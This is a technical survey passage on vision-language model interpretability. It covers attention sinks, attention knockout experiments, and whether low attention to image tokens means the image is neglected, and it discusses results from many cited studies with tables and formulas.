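*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that LLaVA-1.5-7B has two kinds of visual sink and that earlier research may have confused them. Some arise inside the language model, as Kang and colleagues described. Others come from the vision encoder, where three to five patches per image have unusually long vectors like those Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2. These sinks pass through the projector into the language model, where they have large values in coordinates 982, 2494 and 3263 rather than in 1415 and 2533. During generation, a sink from the vision encoder received on average about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token, and a sink from the language model about eight times as much.

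The inherited sinks hold a coarse summary of the picture. Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the encoder's vectors, averaged over either an image's sink tokens or five random ordinary tokens. The table shows the percentage of images the classifiers labeled correctly for the CLIP encoder.

| Property of the image | Chance | Ordinary tokens | Inherited sink tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the object | 10.0 | 51.2 | 86.5 |
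| Brightness of the scene | 25.0 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Quarter of the image holding the object | 25.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 |
| Number of objects | 25.0 | 44.7 | 55.5 |

The sinks held much more information than five random patches about what the picture showed, but hardly more about where it was in the image. Five random patches are a weak comparison, though, because all of them may miss the object. Comparing the sinks with an average over all the ordinary tokens would have shown whether the sinks hold anything that the rest of the image doesn't.

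Luo and colleagues also tested whether the language model can use this summary. They sorted 600 questions by how complex the picture was and how much of it the question concerned. With the inherited sinks as its only image tokens, the model did well on questions about the whole of a simple picture. On questions about details in complex pictures, it did better without the sinks. Moving the sinks to the front of the image sequence, where all later image tokens can attend to them, raised average scores on a set of general benchmarks by only 0.02 to 0.42 points in four other models.

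Kang and colleagues chose which tokens to block in LLaVA-1.5 by coordinates 1415 and 2533, so their test may have missed the inherited sinks. If so, Visual Attention Redistribution would count those sinks as ordinary image tokens. Because it divides the freed weight in proportion to existing weights, each sink would get about seven times as much as a typical patch. Part of the method's gains might therefore come from strengthening the sinks' summary of the whole image, though nobody has tested this.

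An inherited sink misleads someone reading a heat map in a different way from an empty one. A bright patch of blank sky may supply the answer with information about the whole picture rather than the sky. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that sinks that look alike can serve different computations. Some let a head suppress its output, and others share information between tokens.

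### Lost sinks and lost text ability

Sinks in the text appear to matter as well. Turning a language model into a vision-language model often makes it worse at purely textual tasks, especially those that require a strict answer format. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) links this loss to damage to the text sink.

They took the language model back out of six vision-language models and compared each with a text-only reference model. The main test was 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or an exact phrase. They also measured how strongly the text-only model concentrates its attention on a sink. If $a$ is the weight on the sink in one head for one query, the Sink Strength is the median, over heads and queries in about the last ten layers, of

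$$\log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A Sink Strength of 0 means that the typical head puts half its weight on the sink. Qwen3-8B had a Sink Strength of 2.36, or a weight of about 0.91. The two vision-language models compared with it kept their sinks and lost 1.8 and 5.4 percentage points on the instructions. Three models compared with older Qwen models, whose Sink Strengths were between 1.18 and 1.44, lost 7.9 to 9.6 points. The model compared with Olmo-3, which had a Sink Strength of 0.24, lost 18.7 points.

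Across the six pairs, the rank correlation between Sink Strength and the change in the score was 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six pairs share only four text-only models, which differ in many ways besides their sinks. In a wider set of 17 pairs, the correlation was 0.88. Further training on text alone did not have the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 adapted to longer texts lost no points on the instructions, while the vision-language version lost 9.6.

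Choi and colleagues think a strong sink absorbs weight that would otherwise spread over irrelevant tokens and disturb the model's tracking of exact wording. Their evidence that Sink Strength predicts the loss is stronger than their evidence that a damaged sink causes it. They think Qwen3 protects its sink by normalising queries and keys separately in each head, but adding this normalisation to another model before training it on images did not give the same protection. Their results are still a reason for caution about methods that take weight from text sinks while the model is answering.

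### What removing sinks from an attention map repairs

A researcher who only wants a clearer attention map can remove the visual sinks in a separate run, without changing the model that answers. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested this kind of correction on V*, a benchmark of small details in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of the image's attention and lay outside the box around the object in question. In seven of ten recent models, sinks held 24% to 81% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest.

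The seven models include three versions of Gemma-4, in which massive activations do not reliably identify the sinks. In all seven, however, the sinks' keys point the same way as the text sink's key once the average image key has been subtracted. To test whether this direction causes the high weight, Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key in four models. Those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9% when they were given a random key of the same length.

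The correction therefore changes only the keys. With $\hat u$ for the direction of the text sink's key, it replaces the key of each sink token by

$$k_j - \big(\langle k_j, \hat u\rangle - \mathrm{median}_m \langle k_m, \hat u\rangle\big)\,\hat u$$

where the median runs over all image tokens. The token then matches the sink direction no better than a typical patch does, but its value stays the same. The table shows what happened in the four models that have sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole input.

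| Model | Most-attended image token lies on the target (before → after) | Share of the question's attention on the text sink (before → after) | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 97% |

The attention that had gone to the visual sinks went back to the text sink, and the target gained none. It became the brightest spot only because the sinks were no longer brighter. The answers hardly changed because the sinks had supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output at a layer where they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image.

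Correcting the map makes it more useful for finding things. Zhang and colleagues had models enlarge the most-attended part of the picture while reasoning. On V*, the crop from Qwen3-VL-8B's raw map missed the target in 78% of the cases, compared with 10% for the corrected map. Across seven models and four benchmarks, crops from the corrected maps raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for crops from the raw maps.

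Choosing the right layer can help as much as removing the sinks. At Qwen3-VL-8B's best layer, the most-attended image token lay on the target in 80% of the pictures without any correction, although finding that layer required knowing where the targets were. Sinks in this model appear near the middle of the network and persist almost to the end. *SAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern: maps from early and final layers highlight nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while those from middle layers change with the prompt.

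The same correction fails in Gemma-4. Most of its layers attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens. The text sink lies outside that stretch, so a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Their value vectors are of ordinary size and make up most of what attention adds in those layers. Removing them changed the model's output without clearing the attention map. The correction also might not remove the inherited sinks that Luo and colleagues describe. These receive only about seven times as much attention as ordinary tokens, far below the threshold of 100 times the even share, and nobody has shown that their key vectors point in the sink direction.

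Removing sinks also doesn't make a model use the relevant region more. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image instead of letting it return to the text sink, attention to the target rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve. The answers barely change when the sinks are removed, so the correction doesn't test whether they depend on the patches that remain bright. A model could be answering from its language prior even if its corrected map is centred on the right object.

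## Blocking attention to the image and observing the answer

A heat map, even one without sinks, shows only how attention was distributed. To find out whether an answer depended on attention to the image, researchers block that attention and check whether the answer changes. The usual method, attention knockout, sets chosen attention weights to zero while the model runs.

### How attention knockout works

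The researcher chooses a set of source tokens $S$, such as all the image tokens, and a set of receiving tokens $T$, such as the last token before the answer. In the chosen layers, a program adds minus infinity to every match score between the two sets before the softmax function turns scores into weights:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

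The blocked weights become exactly 0, and the others grow until they sum to 1 again. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the first is an image patch. After the knockout, the other two have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A knockout therefore removes what the image would have added and increases what the other tokens add. If the image received 5% of a head's weight, the other weights grow by about 5%, but if it received 80%, they grow fivefold.

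The number of blocked layers matters because each token retains information from earlier layers. Kim, Kim and Han (2025) found in *Map the Flow* that information got past a block that covered too few layers, so they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time. The method also needs attention weights to block. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves Qwen3.5 out of its knockout test because most of that model's layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of full attention.

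Choosing which tokens to hide the image from is harder, because image content often reaches the last token through the question tokens. Suppose the image ends at position $e$ and the model is generating at position $t$. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, use the term lazy blocking for setting the attention weights on the image to zero for token $t$ alone, which leaves the route through the question tokens open. Their alternative, total blocking, sets these weights to zero for all tokens from $e+1$ to $t$, so nothing from the image can reach the answer at that step.

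### The moment at which a model needs the image

Gupta and colleagues studied when a model needs the image while writing a longer answer. Their Fruit-Math task pairs 938 photographs of fruit with unrelated arithmetic puzzles. The model has to name the fruit in one sentence and solve the puzzle in the next. The puzzle contains no clue about the fruit, so the model has to identify it from the image or guess.

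The researchers ran two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. For each output token, they averaged the attention over all layers and heads. They then subtracted the average attention that each part of the input received over all steps and examples, which removes constant effects such as the weight on an attention sink.

Attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name, where its share was 3.0 to 6.3 percentage points higher than in the words leading up to it. Attention to the puzzle peaked at the numerical answer. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B was instructed to solve the puzzle first, the two peaks changed order, so the peaks depend on what the model is writing rather than its position in the response. Attention to the image also stayed high one step after the fruit's name, when that name had become the model's latest input, so a peak can reflect the word just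 written as well as the next word.

Gupta and colleagues then blocked attention to the image at different moments. The table shows the percentage of fruits that each model named correctly.

| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
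| Total, in the words just before it | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, total blocking at the fruit's name cut accuracy from 64.9% to 15.0%, while total blocking during the words before it did not reduce accuracy. In both 7-billion-parameter models, lazy blocking alone would have understated the dependence on the image by about 18 points. For Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction and the puzzle came before the image, so the causal mask prevented their tokens from attending to it. Under lazy blocking, image information in that model must have leaked through the few formatting tokens after the image and the words already written.

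The comparison establishes the timing well but is weaker at ruling out general damage from the block. The words before the name follow a prescribed format that a model can complete without using the image, and the block may disrupt a model more when it has to choose a content word.

Knockouts of other parts of the input had different effects. When Gupta and colleagues hid the instruction at the point where the model moves from the fruit to the puzzle, LLaVA-OneVision-7B still named the fruit, but the share of responses with any answer to the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2%. Hiding the first token of the input throughout did no harm, although that token received about 30% of the attention in one example. Accuracy on the fruit rose to 71.1%.

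This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, who found that language models break down without their first tokens. But Xiao and colleagues dropped all the early tokens, whereas Gupta and colleagues hid only one. The next token may have taken over as the sink, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

### What models write without the image

Under total blocking, every model still gave some correct answers, even though nothing from the image could reach the step at which it started generating the fruit's name. Gupta and colleagues read the responses to find out why.

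LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell back on its language prior, answering "banana" for about 580 of the 938 photographs, although only 73 showed bananas. In about half of its responses, the smallest model put words from the puzzle into the sentence about the fruit, for example calling the fruit "chairs" or "cookies". In about 44% of its responses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B indicated that there was nothing to see, for example by writing that the fruit was "not applicable".

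Both Qwen models sometimes recovered. In one response, which was scored as correct, the model wrote that the fruit was "not oranges" but a close-up of oranges. The block lasted only one step, so the model could attend to the image again after writing "not".

Accuracy is therefore a crude measure of what a knockout does. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B scored 6.4% under lazy blocking and 31.1% under total blocking, even though total blocking removes more information. Lazy blocking produced more leaks and denials, which always count as wrong, while a guess from the prior is sometimes right. In the Qwen models, the recovered answers cause accuracy to understate how necessary the image was at the fruit's name.

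### Image content stored in the question

Blocking all attention to the image closes every route from the image to the answer at once. In 2024, Kaduri and colleagues tested the routes separately as InternVL2-76B described 80 photographs. They first blocked attention from the generated tokens to the image tokens in every layer, so information from the image could reach the answer only through the tokens of the request "describe the image".

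The model still named prominent objects and some basic spatial relations. A second language model compared the objects in each description with those in the original description, giving an F1 score of 0.4. The practical maximum was about 0.8, because that model matched objects imperfectly even when the knockout changed almost nothing. The vision-language model had evidently stored a rough summary of the photograph in the tokens of the request, whose wording is the same for every photograph. Finer details came directly from the image tokens.

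Kaduri and colleagues then did the reverse, hiding the image from the request but not from the generated tokens, and the score fell to 0. They concluded that the model depends on the summary stored in the request. Another possible explanation is that the block disrupted the model too much for it to write anything sensible.

To compare layers, they applied each block only from a certain layer onward. The score rose steeply as the starting point moved from layer 20 to layer 40, and blocking from layer 40 onward made hardly any difference. Descriptions became only slightly worse when the model could access the image in just the middle quarter of its layers. The first few layers contributed little, although their image attention share was the highest.

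Short answers can depend even more on the question tokens. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B counting questions and blocked either the question tokens or the answer tokens from attending to the image. When the model answered immediately, blocking the answer tokens did not reduce accuracy, but blocking the question tokens did, unless the block began late in the network.

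When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image lowered its accuracy. The loss disappeared when the prompt already listed the colours needed to answer the question. In a task with a follow-up question, it also disappeared once the model had written down those colours itself. But the loss did not depend only on the text. When the first 64 tokens of an answer were the same, blocking attention after that point lowered accuracy by 6 points if the question tokens could attend to the image and by 14 points if they could not.

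According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, models normally use a direct route from image to answer to recognise objects, a route through the text for spatial relations, and either one for localisation, depending on the data. When the experimenters blocked a model's usual route, it could still solve the tasks through the other. They also replaced the image with noise and copied in only the text tokens' vectors from a run with the real image, which was enough for the model to solve the tasks.

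This helps explain why researchers who tested similar tasks with different knockouts reached conflicting conclusions. A large drop in performance shows that the model could not compensate for the block. As Osaka and colleagues point out, an unchanged average doesn't show that the model didn't use the image, because another route may have supplied the same information, and changes to individual answers can cancel out.

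### Videos and answer options

If a prompt contains several possible answers, the model may take in image content mainly while processing those answers. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 100 videos and pairs of Italian sentences. One sentence in each pair was true and the other differed in a single detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. The model had to choose between them while the researchers blocked attention to the video from one part of the text at a time, in all layers.

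The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points for sentences about spatial relations and about causes.

| Text that could not attend to the video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, causal | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to choose | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
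| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

Access to the video raised accuracy by 13 to 19 points over the text alone, and hiding the video from the instruction and both options removed most of that gain. Hiding it from the response made almost no difference, so the option tokens already contained the visual information the model needed. Within the options, nouns were consistently among the words that depended most on the video.

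The small effect of the instruction is weak evidence about questions in general, because the instruction was the same sentence for every video and asked about nothing specific. In *Map the Flow*, information from the video did pass into questions about the direction or number of moving objects, and from there to the correct option.

Sentences about the order of events gave irregular results. Both models chose correctly less than half the time even with full access to the video, partly because they preferred certain wordings. When the choice between sentences depended on the word "while", for example, the models were right in only 13% and 17% of cases. Because the models were wrong so often, a knockout on this task mostly shows how their mistakes arise.

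*Map the Flow* also tests whether the routes identified by knockouts are sufficient for answering questions. The experimenters kept only those routes, which included no direct connection from the video to the last token. A model they had trained on videos scored 51.2% on a benchmark of video questions with 42% of its attention connections left, and 51.5% with all of them. When the same number of connections was removed at random, it scored 40.1%.

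### Heads that locate an object and heads that recall a fact

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) traced how models produce a box around an object. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 either to list the objects in a photograph or to give the coordinates of one. They then blocked all later tokens from attending to that object's image tokens, four layers at a time. Accuracy fell most when they blocked attention in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and in the middle to late layers of InternVL-3.5.

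To find the heads responsible, they paired 50 photographs with copies from which a program had erased the object. Using the same head-swapping method as Golovanevsky and colleagues, they measured how far one head's output from the original photograph restored the right answer for the copy. If $P$ is the perplexity of the right answer, the head's mediation fraction is

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{erased}} - P_{\text{replaced}}}{P_{\text{erased}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

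If the perplexity is 10 for the erased copy, 4 for the original and 7 after replacing one head's output, that head has a mediation fraction of 0.5. Most heads scored close to 0, and the high-scoring heads were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 and 16 to 22 of InternVL-3.5. The ten best heads for naming an object and the ten best for drawing a box around it shared only one or two heads.

Removing the boxing heads damaged the boxes much more than removing heads with scores near 0, though random heads would have been a stricter control. Removing the naming heads also damaged the boxes, so these models seem to identify an object before they outline it.

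The predicted boxes depended on where the object's content lay. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues pasted copies of the object's tokens into the surrounding patches, the box grew to match. Their conclusion that the arrangement of tokens inside the object is largely irrelevant fits LLaVA-1.5-7B, where shuffling those tokens left accuracy at 35.3%, but not InternVL-3.5, where it lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%. In both models, the answer changed with the relevant content, so these tests show that the models use this content, without relying on an attention map.

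Some questions require a model to disregard the picture. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models 469 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are. Models often answered the second question with the colour in the picture, giving the usual colour in only 18% to 56% of cases.

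For pictures where a model had answered the questions about the colour shown and the usual colour as intended, Lietzow and colleagues looked for the heads that determined which colour it gave, and identified between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads. When they zeroed the output of the heads promoting the switch to the usual colour at the last token, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour changed, compared with 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They infer that these models report what is in the picture by default and need a small set of heads to override it.

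"By default" may be too strong. The removal affected only the last token, and answers about the picture may have survived because many heads carry the same visual information. When Lietzow and colleagues selected heads by changing the picture instead of the question, removing them changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture.

Their attention measurements give reason for caution about relying on the image attention share. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads gave the image 19 to 24 percentage points more attention, on average, when the question concerned the picture. In PaliGemma, a third model family, they gave the image 50% to 90% of their attention for both questions, with almost no difference between the two, but the content they passed on changed. An auditor tracking the share in PaliGemma would therefore see nearly the same figures whether the model was reporting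 the picture or its prior knowledge.

### Damage, need and location

A drop in accuracy after a knockout may mean that the model lacked information, or that the block put it into a state unlike any in its training. Osaka and colleagues separated these explanations by exchanging image content instead of blocking it. Partway through an answer, they replaced the keys and values of all image tokens with those from an altered picture with a different correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the new count only if the replacement happened before it had written down the colours it needed. General damage would not push answers towards one particular number, so at least part of the drop in accuracy in their knockouts came from missing content.

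When a knockout corrects a model's mistakes, its effect is also hard to explain as damage. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about one image while showing it five irrelevant ones. The extra images lowered accuracy by 13.1 points, and telling the model which image to use restored only 2.3 of them. Blocking attention from the text tokens to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of the errors those images had caused and made only 5% of the correct answers wrong. Blocking attention between the images in the same layers corrected 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong.

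Even a clean knockout of the whole image doesn't test an attention map. It removes access to all the patches at once, so it can show that the model needed the image at a certain moment but not which part it needed. The Fruit-Math results would look the same if attention at the fruit's name had fallen mostly on the table under the fruit. A model may also need a connection to the image without needing the exact weights that a heat map displays. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) replaced the attention scores of 15 models with preset values instead of cutting the connections, and the results indicated that much of the models' attention is redundant.

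## Whether low attention to image tokens means the image is neglected

Image tokens often make up most of a vision-language model's input but receive a small share of its attention, and that share usually shrinks as the model writes a longer answer. Many researchers interpret this as the model neglecting the image and answering from text. That interpretation is correct only if the answer still needs information from the image and the model has failed to use it, and attention weights alone cannot establish either condition. Whether attention to the image is low also depends on how it is measured.

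### Total share and share per token

Suppose an output token gives 0.30 of its attention to 576 image tokens, 0.20 to 60 question tokens and the remaining 0.50 to an attention sink. The average image token receives 0.30/576, or 0.00052, and the average question token receives 0.20/60, or 0.0033. A researcher could report from this run either that the image gets 1.5 times as much total attention as the question, or that the average question token gets 6.4 times as much as the average image token.

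The total is the better guide to neglect, because it limits how much image content can enter the output token at that step. The average per image token would still be 0.00052 if 0.29 of the 0.30 fell on the dog that the user asked about. The average also depends on resolution. A picture of 672 by 672 pixels can fill 2,304 tokens, and with the same total of 0.30 each would get only 0.00013 on average. But the total has no natural threshold for neglect. An even spread over the 637 tokens in this example would give the image 0.90, and by that standard 0.30 is low.

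Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, measured how LLaVA-1.5-7B distributed attention across its input while responding to 1,000 image-text pairs. Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but after the second layer, 85% of the attention went to the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the sequence. In the first two layers, the average image token received about half as much attention as the average system-prompt token. In later layers, it received 0.21% as much.

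The system prompt is a poor standard of comparison because it contains the first token, which usually acts as an attention sink. Chen and colleagues suggested that early layers gather image content onto a few "anchor tokens", which later layers attend to instead of the image tokens. That can't explain the attention to the system prompt, because it comes before the image in LLaVA-1.5 and the causal mask keeps it from taking in anything from the picture. The model still depends on the system prompt, though. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of it, a caption-quality score fell from 100.3 to 17.5. Comparing image tokens with question tokens would be a better test of neglect than the figure of 472.

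More recent research uses Relative Attention per Token, which *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes as a measure of the attention each type of token receives. It needs to be interpreted as carefully as any other per-token average.

### Deleting image tokens

Chen and colleagues used their finding to make models faster. Their method, FastV, ranks the image tokens at a chosen layer by the average attention they receive from all other tokens, then deletes the lowest-ranked ones for the rest of the network. The table shows how deleting tokens after layer 2 affected LLaVA-1.5-7B.

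| Image tokens deleted | Captions (Nocaps, score) | Questions about photographs (A-OKVQA, %) | Exam questions with images (MMMU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 76.7 | 34.8 |
| 50% | 99.7 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
| 75% | 94.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 |
| 90% | 72.1 | 70.1 | 35.0 |

The model could evidently do without half of its image tokens because many of them repeat what others contain, not because they received little attention. In a retrained copy of the model, deleting a random half gave a caption score of 99.5, compared with 100.1 for deleting the half with the least attention. Deleting 90% lowered the caption score by more than a quarter, so tokens that each received very little attention still mattered together. The score on the exam questions didn't change at any level of deletion, which suggests that the model's answers to them depended little on the image.

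The image still matters after layer 2. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, deleted every image token for the last layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers. Accuracy on a set of maths questions was 72.3% normally, 73.1% without image tokens in the last five layers, and 52.1% without them in the last 15.

### Attention that falls as the answer lengthens

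In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) coined the term "visual forgetting" for the decline in image attention during long reasoning. They studied QVQ-72B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. After about a fifth of its response, attention to the image had largely faded in a middle layer.

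*Don't Blink* (2026) reports a similar decline in attention to the box around the relevant evidence. Across three models and three sets of questions, it fell by 57% to 91% between the start of the response and the end of the answer. It was already low at the start, and on maths questions Qwen3-VL-8B's average fell from 0.024 to 0.003.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) calls visual forgetting the fundamental cause that keeps reasoning from reaching its full potential on image tasks. Its evidence is that showing the model the image again during reasoning raised both attention to the image and accuracy. But accuracy ended only about 1.5% above that of ordinary reasoning, which is a small gain if visual forgetting is the fundamental cause.

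Part of the decline occurs because each new text token adds a term to the softmax denominator while the number of image tokens stays fixed, as *Look on Demand* (2026) explains. Suppose the exponentials of a head's match scores sum to 30 for the image and 70 for the text, which gives the image a share of 0.30. If the model then writes 200 tokens that add 0.5 each, the total rises to 200 and the image's share drops to 0.15, although the query matches the image as well as before. This dilution halves what the head passes on from the image, but it happens in any long response, whether or not the model still needs the image.

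Sun and colleagues tested whether QVQ still needed the image after it had begun reasoning. They interrupted the reasoning at different points, deleted the image and let the model finish from the text. They first excluded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer without the image. On the rest, accuracy was 43.1% with the image throughout and 40.9% when they deleted it halfway. Deleting it early lowered accuracy by about 20%. They concluded that the model relies too much on its own text in the later stages of reasoning. However, the results would be the same if the model had already written down what it needed from the image by the halfway point.

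Sammani and Deligiannis ran a similar experiment on eight newer models. In all eight, image attention peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, in percent, when Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all image tokens partway through the response.

| Image deleted after | Maths (WeMath) | Logic (LogicVista) | Mixed questions (MMStar) | Illusions and false premises (HallusionBench) |
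|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3 | 50.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| 50 tokens | 64.6 | 34.4 | 64.2 | 73.9 |
| 100 tokens | 69.9 | 42.9 | 66.3 | 73.6 |
| 200 tokens | 71.7 | 49.1 | 68.0 | 73.9 |
| 300 tokens | 72.0 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 73.8 |

They treat 200 tokens as a generally good point to drop the image. But their results understate the harm of late deletion, because they include responses that had already ended. On HallusionBench, few answers seem to have reached 200 tokens. The model can also keep using the image well after its attention to it peaks. On the logic questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 16 points when they deleted the image after 100 tokens, and still lost 4 when they deleted it after 300, by which point it was giving the image less attention.

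### What else could explain low attention

These experiments leave several explanations open besides neglect. The image tokens may be redundant, so that a few carry the same information as hundreds. The model may already have copied their content into the question tokens or its own generated text. Or the question may require little visual information. For example, recognizing that a picture shows a kitchen is usually enough to say whether it contains an oven. Different interventions distinguish these explanations.

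| Explanation | Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The image tokens are redundant | Delete a random part of them, then all of them | Little change at first, then a large loss |
| The content has moved into text tokens | Delete the image early in the response, then late | A large loss early, little or none late |
| The question needs little of the image | Hide or blur the relevant region | Little change in accuracy |
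| The model neglects the image | Change the picture so that the right answer changes | The old answer, although the model can answer correctly about the new picture alone |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model. Only the intervention in the last row requires a model that uses the image properly to change its answer. Under the others, an unchanged answer may be reasonable.

### Removing the evidence from the picture

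In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested models' dependence on the image without measuring attention. They started from a result on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. When they randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens before these reached the language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost only about 3% in accuracy.

Removing or masking the picture itself lowered scores much more than deleting tokens did. Without any image, all seven models tested scored between 50% and 57%, close to chance. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 94% on intact pictures and 76% when black masks covered three quarters of the area, a loss of 18 points. Randomly deleting three quarters of the image tokens lowered its score by only about 3 points. As Lan and colleagues acknowledge, the vision encoder had probably spread information about each object over many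 tokens before the deletion. A random deletion also leaves some patches of nearly every object. This redundancy explains much of the surprisingly small loss from deleting tokens.

They then used pictures that did contain the object in question. They blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often models still said the object was there.

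| Model | Intact (%) | Object blacked out (%) | Box blacked out (%) | Object replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

A black patch in the shape of a dog still shows a dog's outline, so "yes" may be a reasonable inference. Even a black box doesn't prove that the object is absent. Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" in 84% of cases when a box hid the object but in only 34% when something else visibly replaced it, so its answers do depend on what the picture shows. The "yes" answers after replacement are harder to justify, because the right answer is then "no" unless a second example of the object remained elsewhere in the picture. In these cases, the rest of the scene and the language prior seem to outweigh what the picture shows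 where the object was.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for smaller reactions. For each question $q$ about an image $x$, a program finds the region that the question concerns and blurs it, which gives an altered image $x_\sigma$. The Visual Sensitivity Index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities $f$ before and after:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\Vert\, f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big)$$

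Zhang counts a model as insensitive on a question if the index is below 0.05. Across six models and three benchmarks, this was true of 40% to 97% of questions. The threshold is fairly generous. If blurring lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.80, which doubles the probability of "No", the index is 0.037 and the model still counts as insensitive.

The models did react to the image as a whole. Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to blurring a region on 41.5% of 200 questions, but to blurring the whole picture on only 6%. Zhang locates the problem between the vision encoder and the output. On 83 insensitive questions, simple classifiers detected whether a picture was blurred from each encoder's vectors with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of these cases.

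Zhang considers this consistent with a failure to route visual information to the output. But a classifier can detect blur that doesn't change the correct answer. If a blurred dog is still recognisable, a good model should still answer "Yes". Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this partly to how their encoders learned from images, but it would fit at least as well if some questions need no fine detail. Not all the insensitivity is harmless, however. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth where it was least sensitive, and none wrong in the fifth where it was most sensitive.

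### Whether the answer still needs the image

A blur may leave the needed information in place. Osaka and colleagues avoided this difficulty by controlling exactly what information the answer required and where the model could get it. They note that a fall in attention to the image doesn't imply a fall in the cost of cutting that attention off, so they measured the cost directly. If $A$ is accuracy, the knockout loss is

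$$\Delta = A_{\text{with image access}} - A_{\text{after blocking}}$$

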